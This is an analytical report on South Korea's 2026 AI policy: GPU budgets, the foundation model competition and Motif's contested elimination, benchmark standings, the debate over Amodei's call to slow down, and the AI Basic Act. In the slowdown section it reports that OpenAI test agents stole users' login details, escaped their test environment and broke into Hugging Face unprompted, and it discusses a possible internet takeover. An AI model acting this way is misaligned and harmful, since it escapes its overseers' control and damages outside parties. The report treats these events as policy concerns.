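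A latecomer doesn't have to repeat all of this. Moonshot says its new designs and training recipes, which it has published, make K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning compute into capability. By November, *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) described another developer's model built on two of these methods. Upstage's second competition model has the same pattern of three low-compute attention layers to every full one. Moonshot also used an early version of K3 to do most of the work of speeding up its own GPU code, and a Korean team could download the finished model and do the same. Building on others' work costs less partly because they have already paid to develop it, but it leaves a team slightly behind them.

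### A trillion tokens at 0.8 won each

The data budget works out at 0.8 won per token. At that price, a book of 100,000 tokens costs 80,000 won (about $55), several times what a reader would pay in a shop. The 8.2 trillion tokens used to train A.X K2 would have cost 6.6 trillion won, more than the 5.6 trillion won proposed for top-level AI models and technology, including GPUs, so the government clearly doesn't mean to buy a whole training set.

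A trillion tokens would be too few for a pre-training set by current standards. Recent sets range from SK Telecom's 8.2 trillion tokens to the 17.5 trillion used for AliceAI, a model with only 3 billion active parameters. Upstage refined 20 trillion tokens into the 10 trillion it used, according to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026). Most pre-training data comes from the web and from other models, and costs little per token.

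The trillion tokens make more sense as material for the end of training, when developers give the model their best text. AliceAI's three later training stages, for long documents and reasoning, used 570 billion tokens in total. In the second stage of training A.X K2, SK Telecom used only about 220 billion tokens of English web text and 60 billion of Korean. A trillion tokens of high-quality text would be a large supply by comparison.

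Developers now find such text by filtering. SK Telecom had a large model rate a sample of documents, trained a small model to reproduce its ratings, and used the small model to score all the documents for educational value and difficulty. For its first stage it kept 40 percent of the English web text and 82 percent of the Korean, presumably because it had only 1.37 trillion tokens of Korean, compared with 9.1 trillion of English. The new model scored over 30 percentage points higher than the old one on some benchmarks, despite training on fewer tokens. SK Telecom attributes much of the improvement to the data, though it also changed the architecture and the later training.

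Filtering can't supply text that isn't on the web, such as most books, exams and company documents. Rights holders have to agree to its use, and 0.8 won may be a reasonable price for it, depending on the licence terms. If a licence covers only the developer that the state invests in, the government will have to pay again when the foundation model teams want the same books. Publishers will ask for more if the licence covers all of these developers, as well as models that anyone can download.

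Nvidia and KAIST are trying to make Korean data instead of buying it. Their joint laboratory, part of a five-year collaboration worth $300 million, plans to release at least a million Korean training samples in 2027, as Jie (2026) reports in *Nvidia, KAIST tackle Korean AI's data shortage*. Many existing datasets are translations, and text that models write in Korean can sound unnatural. The laboratory's head, Kim Hyun-woo, said that filtering and choosing data "takes much more effort" than generating it. Even if each sample had 10,000 tokens, a million samples would total 10 billion tokens, or one percent of the trillion the government wants to buy.

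This kind of data can still be more useful than its size suggests. Nvidia had already generated seven million fictional Koreans from government statistics to make synthetic text more varied and more Korean. LG used them for K-Exaone 2.5.

### The researchers

The 25 billion won for frontier talent is 0.65 percent of the sum for GPUs, and less than the cluster depreciates in ten days. If all of it went on salaries of 250 million won (about $170,000), it would pay for 100 people.

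That looks like the wrong balance, because good engineers are a substitute for GPUs. If they raised the Rubins from 12 to 20 percent of peak speed, the gain would be worth 6,700 more GPUs, which would cost about 2.6 trillion won. Upstage got 80 percent more out of its B200s with software fixes alone, and Moonshot's factor of 2.5 is worth more than doubling a cluster. An experienced team would also be more likely to make 8-bit training work, and without that the Rubins lose much of their advantage.

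In the ministry's defence, the developer that receives the state's investment will presumably pay its own staff, so the 25 billion won is far from all that Korea will spend on the project's researchers. More money also might not have attracted more people, since only one of the five teams took up the ministry's 2025 offer to help pay for recruits from abroad. An engineer who wants to run very large training jobs has had little reason to stay in Korea. A cluster of 10,000 Rubins would give the few dozen people who got to use it a better reason to stay than a subsidy would.

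Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether developers with little compute can make up for it with talent and distillation (training on a stronger model's output). It describes the lack of compute as a huge handicap, since less compute also means fewer experiments. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI together. Korea's frontier developer would start with the same handicap and, unlike the Chinese companies, would not have engineers who have already trained several models near the frontier.

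Under a separate heading, the budget proposal would fund more AI-centred universities and new graduate schools that work with industry. A student who starts a doctorate there in 2027 will finish in about 2031, when the GPUs from the same budget will be due for replacement.

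## August to October 2026: the second evaluation and a lower target

While officials were drawing up the 2027 budget, the science ministry was evaluating the models that the four teams in the foundation model project had built with about 750 GPUs each. On 18 August 2026, it advanced LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage to the third stage. It eliminated Motif Technologies, the startup that had joined late, although Motif's model had the best benchmark scores of the four.

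### The four models

All four teams had published their weights by 31 July. The sizes and licence terms below come from Seo (2026), *750B 초거대부터 최대 처리 토큰 수 100만개까지…'독파모 4강' 스펙 비교*. The scores come from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index as of 13 August.

| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Index score | Commercial use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motif 3 (Motif) | 314 billion | 13 billion | 47 | only with Motif's written permission |
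| Solar Open 2 (Upstage) | 250 billion | 15 billion | 37 | free, but models built on it must carry the Solar name |
| A.X K2 (SK Telecom) | 688 billion | 33 billion | 35 | free |
| K-EXAONE 2.0 (LG) | 750 billion | 37 billion | 31 | free |

The two startups scored higher than SK Telecom and LG with much smaller models. Seo (2026) reports in *'독파모' 참여 모티프 "글로벌 AI 평가서 오픈소스 3위권 진입* that a preview of Motif's model had already reached 44 points in July, about five months after the company joined the project. Kan and colleagues put the total compute cost of Motif 3, including experiments, at about $15 million and call it the best open-source model from outside China. They use "open-source" loosely, since companies must ask permission before putting Motif 3 in a product.

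### Why Motif came last

The ministry kept January's split of points between benchmarks, experts and users, but dropped the benchmarks agreed separately with each team, which had been a weakness of the first evaluation. The South Korean government asked Artificial Analysis to test the models. The Artificial Analysis index combined nine tests in areas such as office work, coding and physics, and accounted for 25 of the 40 benchmark points. Tests by the National Information Society Agency (NIA) accounted for the other 15. Specialist users could award up to 15 points. A panel of 200 members of the public tried the models from 8 to 11 August and could award up to 10.

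Choi, Ahn and Seo (2026), in *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순*, give the full results:

| Part of the evaluation | Maximum | SK Telecom | Upstage | LG AI Research | Motif |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 40 | 22.2 | 22.7 | 20.6 | 24.6 |
| Expert review | 35 | 29.3 | 29.1 | 29.5 | 27.1 |
| Users | 25 | 19.1 | 18.1 | 18.9 | 14.1 |
| Total | 100 | 70.6 | 69.9 | 69.0 | 65.8 |

LG, the clear winner in January, came third. Motif scored 4 points higher than LG on benchmarks, but 2.4 lower with the experts and 4.8 lower with the users. If users had rated Motif's model as highly as Upstage's, Motif would have finished with 69.8 points and LG would have been eliminated.

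Second Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said Motif had outstanding technology but had done somewhat worse on usability and applicability, two criteria that carried a lot of weight. The ministry praised the other three mostly for qualities other than raw performance. Lee Gyu-lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*, mentions LG's reliability and risk management, SK Telecom's large commercial deployments, and Upstage's work with the web portal Daum and the Korean chip company FuriosaAI. These are reasonable things to reward in a project meant to spread Korean AI through the economy, but they have much less to do with the project's original 95 percent target.

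### Motif's objection

On 27 August Motif filed a formal objection. According to Lee Gyu-lee's *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (2026), the company wanted the ministry to publish the detailed scores and criteria, reassess the results, and explain why a model with the best benchmark score had come last overall, but it was not asking for its place back.

One complaint was that Motif led LG by 16 points on the Artificial Analysis index but by only about four in the evaluation. It would explain the difference if the ministry divided index scores out of 100 by four to get marks out of 25. The published scores fit this. SK Telecom's index score of 35 would become 8.75, and subtracting its NIA score from its benchmark total leaves 8.8.

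No model in the world scored close to 100, though. The highest score in August was 63, which would have earned less than 16 of the 25 points. If the ministry had given the world leader full marks and scaled the other scores to match, Motif's lead over LG on this part would have grown to 6.3 points, but Motif would still have been eliminated. If the ministry had instead given full marks to the best of the four teams, the lead would have been 8.5 points and LG would have been eliminated. Neither method is obviously right. The ministry said it had worked out the rules with the teams over several meetings, and that nobody objected to the final version it sent them.

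Motif also asked whether the users had known which company's model they were testing. Kan and colleagues write that none of the testing was blind, and that nobody had explained what tasks the users tried or how they judged the answers. SK Telecom and LG are household names in Korea, so the lack of blinding was a flaw, especially as Motif lost more points on the user scores than on the expert scores. But Upstage is also a startup, and its user score was only a point below SK Telecom's, so fame can't fully explain the user scores.

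Kan and colleagues think some of the experts' grading criteria, such as "future plans" and "ecosystem impact", favour big companies. They also heard that reviewers worried foreign investors might take Motif's technology abroad, which they find puzzling because the project requires teams to open-source their technology. Motif's licence seems a better reason to mark the company down on ecosystem impact, since other Korean businesses could build on the three rival models without asking permission.

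Motif may have tuned its model to the kinds of question in the Artificial Analysis index, a practice known as "benchmaxxing", which could explain the whole discrepancy. As one would expect from tuning, Motif's big lead on the index disappeared on the NIA's tests, where it scored about 12.7 out of 15, by subtraction, and SK Telecom had the top score of 13.4. But all four teams seem to have scored between 12.7 and 13.4, and a test on which everyone gets 85 to 89 percent can't show much difference between a good model and a very good one.

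At first the ministry named only the three surviving teams, to protect the companies. Two days later it added the top score in each category. It published the full results on the evening of 27 August, after Motif asked for them and the other teams agreed. The South Korean government rejected the objection on 11 September and said it would explain its reasons later.

### A clear third place

On 26 August, eight days after the ministry eliminated Motif, Artificial Analysis said South Korea was clearly third in AI, behind the United States and China. Kim reports that the company credited local talent, public investment and the incentives created by the foundation model project. It listed four Korean companies with models above 30 points and mentioned two others, KT and Trillion Labs, that were building their own models. Upstage's best score was now 42, for Solar Pro 4, which was not its competition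 entry. Ha Jung-woo, the former presidential AI secretary, said Korea had overtaken the United States in open-weight models.

The ranking shows how many competitive developers a country has. Money Today's *A "Dokpa-mo" Effect?* (2026) reported that no Korean model had overtaken the best American or Chinese ones, and put the top American score at 63, for an Anthropic model. In mid-August, Willison (2026) recorded 53 for two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro. Motif 3 had 75 percent of the Anthropic model's score, and Solar Pro 4, the best model from a surviving team, had 67 percent. The project's goal of 95 percent would have required 60 points.

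The index offers little support for Ryu's statement on 18 August that the gap to the world's best models was narrower than at the first stage. In 2025 LG's Exaone 4.0 had 88 percent of the leader's score, but that was on an older version of the index with different tests, so the two percentages are not strictly comparable.

DeepSeek shows how quickly the standard rose. In July, its V4 Pro and Motif's preview model both scored 44 points. A month later, Motif's finished model had gained three points, and a new version of V4 Pro had gained nine.

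On 4 September, Artificial Analysis raised the share of private tests in its index from 20 to 40 percent. Developers can't see the questions in these tests, so they can't train on them. Co-founder George Cameron told Jang (2026), in *한국 온 조지 카메론 AA 창업자 "AAII 개편, 모티프 독파모 탈락과 무관"*, that the change had nothing to do with Motif and that the company had been increasing the share for some time. Artificial Analysis (2026) said the change was partly meant to prevent gaming. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which had ranked below a Meta model the day before, rose to second place in the new version.

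A more thorough revision followed on 27 October, when Artificial Analysis (2026) raised the private share to 60 percent. Scores on this version can't be compared with August's, but the distances between models still tell us something:

| | August 2026 | 27 October 2026, new version |
|---|---|---|
| Best American model | 63 | 58 (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| Best Chinese models | at least 53 | 46 (Kimi K3.1 Pro, weights not yet released) |
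| Best Chinese models anyone could download | at least 53 | 32 (GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) |
| Best Korean model | 47 (Motif 3) | none among the published highlights |

Three weeks later Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 61 and came third, behind GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). The American lead over models that anyone could download was then at least 29 points, unless somebody had since released a better one. GLM-5.2 was six points ahead of Motif 3 in August, and GLM-5.2's successor scores only 32 on the new version, so Motif 3 would probably score less than that. Korea is a long way behind second place, but its third place looks safe because no other country was close.

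*'국산 vs 외산' 서울대 AI 한국어 능력 평가 결과 'GPT·클로드 판정승'* (Seo, 2026) reports on a Seoul National University study that tested Korean and foreign models on 9,396 questions in Korean. A foreign model came first in all seven areas. The best Korean model was 3.7 percentage points behind on basic science and 23.6 behind on common sense and context. The comparison put Korean developers at a disadvantage, because the researchers used older models such as Exaone 4.0 and none of the project's. Still, the results support Bae's decision in 2025 not to define sovereign AI as AI that is good at Korean.

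### What Korean workplaces use

Bae welcomed the third place but said Korea was far from satisfied with it. In Money Today's *Bae Kyung-hoon on South Korea's 'Top 3' AI Status*, he added that industry and the public had to use Korean AI much more widely. A month later, in a Facebook post on 29 September, he acknowledged that many workplaces still ran Chinese open-weight models and wrote that Korea should take this seriously. He said the project should next aim for AI that people choose for their work, rather than a few more points on a benchmark.

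A Korean company has good reason to choose a Chinese model. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B scored 52 on the August index, higher than any Korean model, with less than a tenth of Motif 3's parameters and a twenty-seventh of K-EXAONE 2.0's. It fits on a single large GPU, while K-EXAONE 2.0 needs a multi-GPU server. A company that switched from Qwen to K-EXAONE 2.0 would pay more for hardware and get worse answers. It has little reason to switch unless it cares a lot about where its AI comes from or expects trouble from Washington over Chinese models.

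The government's main answer was AI for All, its planned free chatbot, which was meant to serve 10 million people a day. The 250 billion won (about $170 million) proposed for it in 2027 comes to 25,000 won per daily user for the year. Its 2,000 B200 GPUs would give each user about 17 seconds of one GPU's time per day. Because a GPU can answer many people at once, this is probably enough for questions about taxes or homework. The same GPUs would serve far fewer people if users wanted an AI agent to work for an hour on their behalf, and American companies were putting much of their effort into such agents.

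On 20 August Bae expected the service to start at the end of the year and said the use of Korean models could take off then. Seo (2026), in *배경훈 부총리 "GPU만 꽂는 데이터센터 안돼...국산 NPU 실증·글로벌 진출 지원*, reports that the plan was for companies from the foundation model project to take part in the service.

AI for All should give those companies many users and a lot of practice in running a large service. But even if it becomes very popular, it will be weak evidence that anyone prefers Korean models, because the service is free and the government has reserved most of it for them. It would not show, for example, that a factory manager would pick A.X K2 over Qwen. Sales to private companies would be a better test of the goal Bae set in September.

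### Doubts about the project itself

Bae had questioned the project's design before Motif filed its objection. On 25 August he told the cabinet that the ministry probably couldn't keep making companies compete for GPUs. Two days later he said the government had to ask whether an evaluation system from the previous year was still valid when AI changed every three to six months.

Ha Jung-woo went further on 31 August, at his first press conference as standing vice-chair of the strategy committee. Nam reported that he wanted a review of whether the project was true to its original purpose and still viable. He was open to a new frontier project or some other solution. Ha had once run AI research at Naver, whose team the ministry had disqualified in January, but Bae was saying much the same by then.

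In late September Korean media reported that the ministry was reconsidering everything, including whether to hold the third evaluation. The ministry replied that it had not decided to end the project or to set up a special purpose company for a frontier model. Bae said in his Facebook post that week that the project would continue and that Korea should pursue frontier AI at the same time. He also wanted to think less about whom to eliminate and more about how to give startups and small companies enough computing power. The independent legislator Han Dong-hoon did not accept the explanation that AI had changed. According to Nam, he pointed out that American and Chinese AI had already been advancing when the project began, and said that Korea had lacked a strategy.

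On 2 October Ryu tried to settle the matter at a press briefing. He said the review had begun with Claude Mythos Preview in April. From then until mid-June, the ministry asked companies and experts whether it could close the gap by giving the competing teams more GPUs. He said they agreed that Korea had to concentrate its resources instead. He denied that the foundation model project had failed, saying that its target had always been moving and that the ministry had always expected to adjust its goals and tests along the way.

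Han's criticism is hard to answer on those terms. If the ministry knew from the start that the target would move, fast progress abroad was a poor reason to redesign the project after a year. Ryu's better argument was that Mythos had changed what was at stake, because it was powerful enough for its developer to withhold it. The original plan had not allowed for a developer withholding a model for that reason.

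The briefing left reporters so confused about how the two projects were related that the ministry sent a clarification the same night. It said it would choose two finalists in February 2027 and support them through the fourth and last stage, as planned, and that the frontier AI project would be separate and new. Earlier reports had put the selection at the end of 2026, but the February date is more specific and fits the schedule, since the third stage began in September and runs to the end of January. Each team was to get about 1,000 B200s for the third stage.

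Ryu also promised to discuss the criteria for the third evaluation thoroughly with the companies and then have them confirm in writing that they understood the rules. This was a sensible precaution after the arguments with Naver and Motif.

### From matching America to approaching China

At the same briefing, a reporter asked whether the frontier AI project was aiming too high, given what the big American companies spend. Ryu answered that it would be unrealistic to try to compete with them on equal terms. *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진* (Ahn, 2026) quotes him as saying that with about 5 trillion won from the state and the same amount from private investors, Korea could aim for a model close to China's top open models. He thought a model that good would solve a great many problems.

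Four months earlier, Bae had called for models on a par with those of the United States and China. Ryu had now dropped the goal of matching American models and qualified the goal of matching Chinese ones. He was more honest about money, but his target is also much easier to reach, judging by August's scores. Motif had come within six points of GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro with about $15 million of computing. The new target may even be too low, given that the state alone now planned to invest over 200 times that amount.

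October's results suggest otherwise, because the hardest tests separate the models much more. They also show that the target was vague. Korea has to approach 46 points if "China's top open models" includes Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot had yet to release, but only 32 if it means models that people can already download. Either way, the target will have moved by the time a Korean developer has trained a model to meet it. If the Chinese companies stop publishing their best models, as Bae feared they might, the best open model will fall behind the best Chinese one, and officials will have to say which they meant.

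The lower target also weakens one of the reasons for the project. Bae told legislators on 6 October that Korea needed frontier AI to respond to cybersecurity threats and to solve problems humanity could not solve before. But the cyber capability that alarmed Seoul in April belonged to an American model, and Kimi K3 was far behind such models on the hardest tasks in the summer's government tests. A Korean model equal to Kimi K3 would have helped against ordinary attacks but not much against a model like Mythos.

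It also would not give Koreans better answers than they could get by downloading the Chinese model. It would give them a system that neither Washington nor Beijing could object to or withhold, and engineers who know how to build such a model. Those benefits are real, but they are arguments for independence, and the government had presented the frontier AI project mainly as a way to get better AI. Ryu seemed aware of the difficulty and said the ministry was asking experts what target would persuade the public that such a large sum had been worth spending.

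### Does Korea need both projects?

Lee Seong-yeob, the Korea University professor who had earlier tried to distinguish the government's AI programmes, thought a successful frontier model would make the foundation model project pointless, because companies and public bodies would probably use the frontier model instead (Lee Gyu-lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*). He wondered whether the government was keeping the older project only for the sake of its own policy, and suggested that concentrating on frontier AI might work better.

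Bae replied in his September post that industry doesn't need a huge frontier model for everything. A factory may want a cheaper, faster, more secure or more specialised model. This is true, but it doesn't quite answer Lee Seong-yeob, because a developer that can train a big model can usually make good small ones too. Alibaba offers both, and its 27-billion-parameter Qwen beat every model the Korean project had produced. The Korean frontier developer would probably offer both too.

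The two projects' goals had also become more similar. Bae told legislators that the foundation model project aimed to bring its models closer to the open-weight models used worldwide. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so both projects now had roughly the same models as their benchmark, though one had a few thousand older GPUs and the other had 10,000 new ones.

A better defence of the older project is that the frontier AI project may fail, and won't produce a model for some time in any case. Continuing to support the finalists provides a backup and uses relatively little computing power. The 4,000 B200s planned for the two of them in 2027 are equivalent to about 1,000 Rubins, so ending their support would add only a tenth to the frontier cluster's computing power. The few engineers who can lead such work are harder to share between the projects.

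Choi Kyoung-jin, who directs a centre for AI and data policy at Gachon University, worried more about vagueness than redundancy. He pointed out that the foundation model project had been an attempt at a frontier model by the standards of 2025, and that the frontier would be different next year. He therefore said the government should first state what it wanted to achieve and how long that would take. He also suggested that it consider upgrading the existing models, and warned against paying twice for datasets and other resources.

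The ministry partly answered the concern about duplication by saying that technology, people and results from the foundation model project would carry over to the frontier AI project, though whether data could depends on the licences. On goals, Ryu offered only the reference to Chinese models, and on timing, only a date for starting. He wanted to invite applications as soon as parliament passed the budget in December and to choose the developer as early as February.

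The ministry will also choose its two finalists that month, and Ryu said it would take the results of the third evaluation into account when choosing where to invest. The finalists won't automatically get the money. Ryu promised a fair chance to companies outside the project, including startups, so Motif and Naver could apply. But he also thought the finalists had earned some consideration, though he hadn't decided how much.

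If he gives them a large advantage, the criteria of the third evaluation will help decide who builds the frontier model. In August the Artificial Analysis index counted for a quarter of the marks, and the company that did best on it came last overall. An evaluation like that may be a decent way to find a supplier for government offices and factories, but it puts a lot of weight on the wrong things for choosing the team most likely to catch up with Moonshot.

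## September 2026: the call to slow down and Korea's reply

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading AI companies to slow down. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis backed him within nine hours. Lee Seong-yeop noted in a newspaper column that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang were opposed or sceptical. Bae answered on 16 September that Korea could not risk slowing down.

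### What Amodei proposed

Amodei gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The first was that AI was doing more and more of the work of building the next generation of AI, which he thought had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. The second was that AI agents that OpenAI was testing had attacked Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share models. According to Lee Seong-yeop, agents in a security test stole users' login details in May, and in July several agents got around the controls of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's own systems. Nobody had told them to attack the company. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet.

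Under Amodei's proposal, companies could keep training models, but each would let outside evaluators work inside the company with much the same access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Companies in democratic countries would also agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time to study how models go wrong.

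His proposal applied to frontier developers, and Korea had none. Lee Seong-yeop told iNews24 two days later that Korean models were not yet at the level that worried the Americans, so the call would have little effect on Korean development. Choi Byung-ho, the Korea University professor, agreed that no Korean model could escape control and steal or destroy anything. That was a fair description of Korean models in September 2026, but the government was planning the frontier AI project to build much more capable ones.

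### "Speed responsibility"

Bae replied in a social media post whose title said AI needed "speed responsibility", not speed control. ZDNet Korea reports that he took the worries seriously, including the investment race among leading companies and the hard-to-predict risks of AI in sensitive uses. But he wrote that the gap between countries with something close to AGI and countries without it could spread from industry to the economy and national security. He said moderating speed was a very different matter for a country already in front than for one that was still catching up and had to create new markets at the same time.

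He concluded that Korea should speed up AI research and industrial use while adopting effective technical and legal safeguards against deepfakes, cyberattacks, privacy breaches and job losses. These are real problems, but only cyberattacks were among the reasons Amodei called for a slowdown. A rule on deepfakes would not prevent an agent from breaking out of its test environment, which a Korean frontier developer would have to worry about long before it had any customers.

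The National AI Strategy Committee took the same position on 1 October at a seminar on the slowdown debate. Park Jong-jin (2026), in *국가AI전략위 “AI 속도조절 없다”…역량 키우며 검증·통제 강화 제안*, reports that the committee wanted to build frontier models and improve verification and control even faster. Ha Jung-woo, the committee's standing vice-chair, accepted that the risks had grown but called safe frontier AI essential for reaching the top three.

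Kim Sung-hoon, Upstage's chief executive, went further at the seminar. According to iNews24, he said that slowing down at home would lock in the technology gap and deepen Korea's dependence. He argued that Korea should first obtain AI that improves itself, and only then consider slowing down in line with the rest of the world. Amodei thinks developers should approach self-improving AI very carefully, if at all, so Kim would have Korea slow down only after it had reached the dangerous stage. An exemption for followers needs to end before that stage, but Bae did not say at what point.

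### Does a follower make the race worse?

A follower adds to the pressure on the leaders only if they think it might overtake them. A Korean developer aiming to match China's best open models would be behind both the Americans and the Chinese, and it is hard to imagine Anthropic rushing a release because of it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei acknowledged that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Bae was therefore right that, on pressure, leaders and followers are in different positions.

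Korea affects the race much more as a supplier of memory chips. Lee Seong-yeop thought weaker competition could reduce demand for GPUs and therefore for Korean memory. Choi disagreed, because research on keeping powerful models under control also needs a lot of computing power. If Lee Seong-yeop is right, Korea has a commercial reason to want the race to continue. Bae did not mention this reason in the reported parts of his post.

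Risk differs from pressure because it depends on what a model can do and how well its developer controls it. In 2028, a Korean model as good as Mythos Preview could find the same sorts of software flaws that Mythos found in 2026, though defenders would have had two years to fix many of them. A Korean model only as good as Kimi K3 would add less risk, because anyone who wants to misuse a model that capable can already download one. The added risk therefore rises as a follower gets closer to the models that the leaders keep closed. By that measure, the target Vice Minister Ryu set in October was much safer than Bae's original ambition of matching the Americans.

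Many Koreans who commented on the debate favoured a compromise in which developers continue their research but take care over what they release. Yoo Chang-dong, a professor at KAIST, told ZDNet Korea that companies might delay products but would continue research internally, so safety checks belonged at the point of release. He wanted regular inspections with set benchmarks, like those for buildings and factories. Park Ji-hwan, who heads the AI reliability company ThinkforBL, also distinguished between improving a technology and deciding how far society should use it.

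This would work well for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, which can hurt people only once they use it. It would not have prevented the attacks on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents carried them out during testing. Developers of such models need to contain them during development by limiting what they can connect to and having people monitor what they do.

### Could the leaders slow down alone?

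Amodei answered this himself, writing that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead Chinese ones, or the Chinese will pull ahead. If American companies are eight months ahead and drop to half speed while Chinese companies keep their pace, the two are level after 16 months. The Americans will have spent those 16 months on work that would have taken eight at full speed, a gain of eight months. If they stop completely, the Chinese catch up in eight months, so the time gained equals the lead in both cases.

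The extra year or two that Amodei hoped for requires either a slowdown in China as well or an American lead almost that long. The lead could be slightly shorter because Chinese developers would also progress more slowly if they had fewer new American methods to learn from and fewer new models whose output they could train on. Korean developers would slow down for the same reasons. Lee Seong-yeop is probably right that a slowdown might give Korea a chance to narrow the gap, but the gap would close more slowly than the leaders' reduced speed suggests.

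Most of the Koreans interviewed doubted that a slowdown would happen. Kim Dong-hwan, the head of the AI company 42Maru, sympathised with the idea but saw no way to bring China, Russia and North Korea to the same pace. Choi called the plan declaratory. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* cites the huge computing infrastructure behind frontier models as a complication for monitoring or enforcing a slowdown. That seems only half right, because a very large data centre is hard to hide and inspectors could count the chips in it. But it would be much harder for them to know whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

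In November, Amodei praised American steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. But an agreement to report incidents is far easier to reach than one to limit AI progress.

The leaders' ability to hold back therefore depends mainly on China and very little on Korea. Korea could make such an agreement fail only by getting ahead of China or by giving other countries an excuse to exempt themselves. France, Canada, Japan and India can all say that they are catching up and have markets to create. If they all did exempt themselves, China would still be the leaders' first concern, but it would be harder to ask China to join.

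Bae's argument also assumes that falling behind in AI would badly harm Korea. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) questions the American version of this assumption. He agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long, and why models should decide everything when manufacturing, energy, engineers and alliances also matter.

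These questions are difficult for Bae because Korea is strong in some of the things on Bauschard's list, especially manufacturing. If factories still matter a lot once somebody has AGI, Korea will do reasonably well with a model a year behind. If AGI makes everything else unimportant, a Korean model a year behind may not help much. The case for refusing to slow down is strongest between these two extremes, where a model close to the frontier is worth much more than one further behind.

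### A voice in the rules

Several Koreans worried less about the slowdown than about the rules that might come with it. A professor of AI told ZDNet Korea that if the big companies also led on safety standards, it could look like "kicking away the ladder" after climbing it. Kim Dong-hwan expected the leading companies' own tests to become the international standard unless governments agreed on something else, and wanted requirements to depend on a company's size and its model's risk. David Sacks, a former Trump official, was similarly suspicious of the American companies. Berkowitz reports that Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise the call was a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain.

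Varying the requirements by risk makes more sense than varying them by company size, because a company as small as Motif can build a powerful model and needs to secure it as well as a large company does.

The argument that capability earns a country influence has some support. In CSIS's *AI Security Strategy and South Korea's Challenges*, Sunha Bae and So Jeong Kim say that Korea needs a certain level of AI capability and cyber defence to remain a viable partner for the United States and Britain as those countries modernise their own systems. They also want Korea to take an active part in American and British safety assessments. A Korean frontier developer would be useful in those assessments, because people who have trained large models know better where such models go wrong.

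But it isn't the only way in, as Britain's AI Security Institute showed with Mythos Preview. Researchers who want a capable model to practise on can also download Kimi K3. Lee Han-ul, vice-president of the AI security company AIM Intelligence, argued at the October seminar that Korea should be able to evaluate and control AI models independently while working with other countries. That ability would cost far less than 10,000 GPUs, and Korea could have it sooner.

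### The AI Basic Act

Korea already has an AI law, the AI Basic Act, which came into force on 22 January 2026 and imposes stricter duties on two kinds of system. The first is high-impact AI, meaning systems likely to have a significant effect on people's lives, safety or basic rights, which depends mostly on what they are used for. The second is systems above a training compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Operators of systems in the second group must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and maintain a risk-management system that monitors and responds to safety incidents.

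The frontier AI project's planned cluster could cross that threshold in a single 90-day run, but it does not have to:

| Training run | Estimated compute, as a share of the threshold |
|---|---|
| A.X K2, SK Telecom's second competition model | 1.6 percent |
| Pre-training a model like Kimi K3 | 10 to 19 percent |
| 90 days on 10,000 Rubin GPUs, cautious estimate | 70 percent |
| 90 days on 10,000 Rubin GPUs, central estimate | 160 percent |

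A Korean developer could therefore reach Ryu's target, a model close to China's top open ones, without taking on any of the extra duties. Yet Kimi K3 can already carry out some simulated cyberattacks on its own. The threshold will also cover fewer capable models as methods improve, because developers will need less compute to reach the same ability. Choi Dae-seon, who runs an AI safety research centre at Soongsil University, said at the October seminar that the law's categories of high-impact and high-compute AI could not adequately manage the risks of frontier models, which are becoming more general and less predictable.

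The penalties are weak as well. Before the Act took effect, the science ministry promised not to impose fines for at least a year, so the grace period could end at about the time the ministry chooses a frontier developer. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), which is how much value the planned cluster will lose every 17 minutes. A company that depends on the state for its GPUs has stronger reasons than the fine to obey the ministry, but a rival that pays for its own chips may not.

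Legislators introduced nine bills to amend the AI Basic Act between 22 June and 3 August alone, according to Ahn Se-jun (2026), *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. Two bear directly on frontier models. Kim Sung-won of the opposition People Power Party wants the state to be able to designate and manage models that seriously threaten national security or public safety. If officials could designate a model for its abilities, a developer could not avoid the rules by staying under 10²⁶ FLOP. Kim Hyun of the ruling Democratic Party wants operators to set in advance what an AI agent may do, and to manage the risks of connecting it to outside systems. This proposal is much closer to what went wrong at OpenAI than anything in Bae's post. All nine bills were still pending in early August.

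The changes that had taken effect by then were amendments that the South Korean government put into force on 21 July. They have little to do with dangerous models: they require public bodies to consider AI products first when making purchases, and provide for help for people who struggle to use AI.

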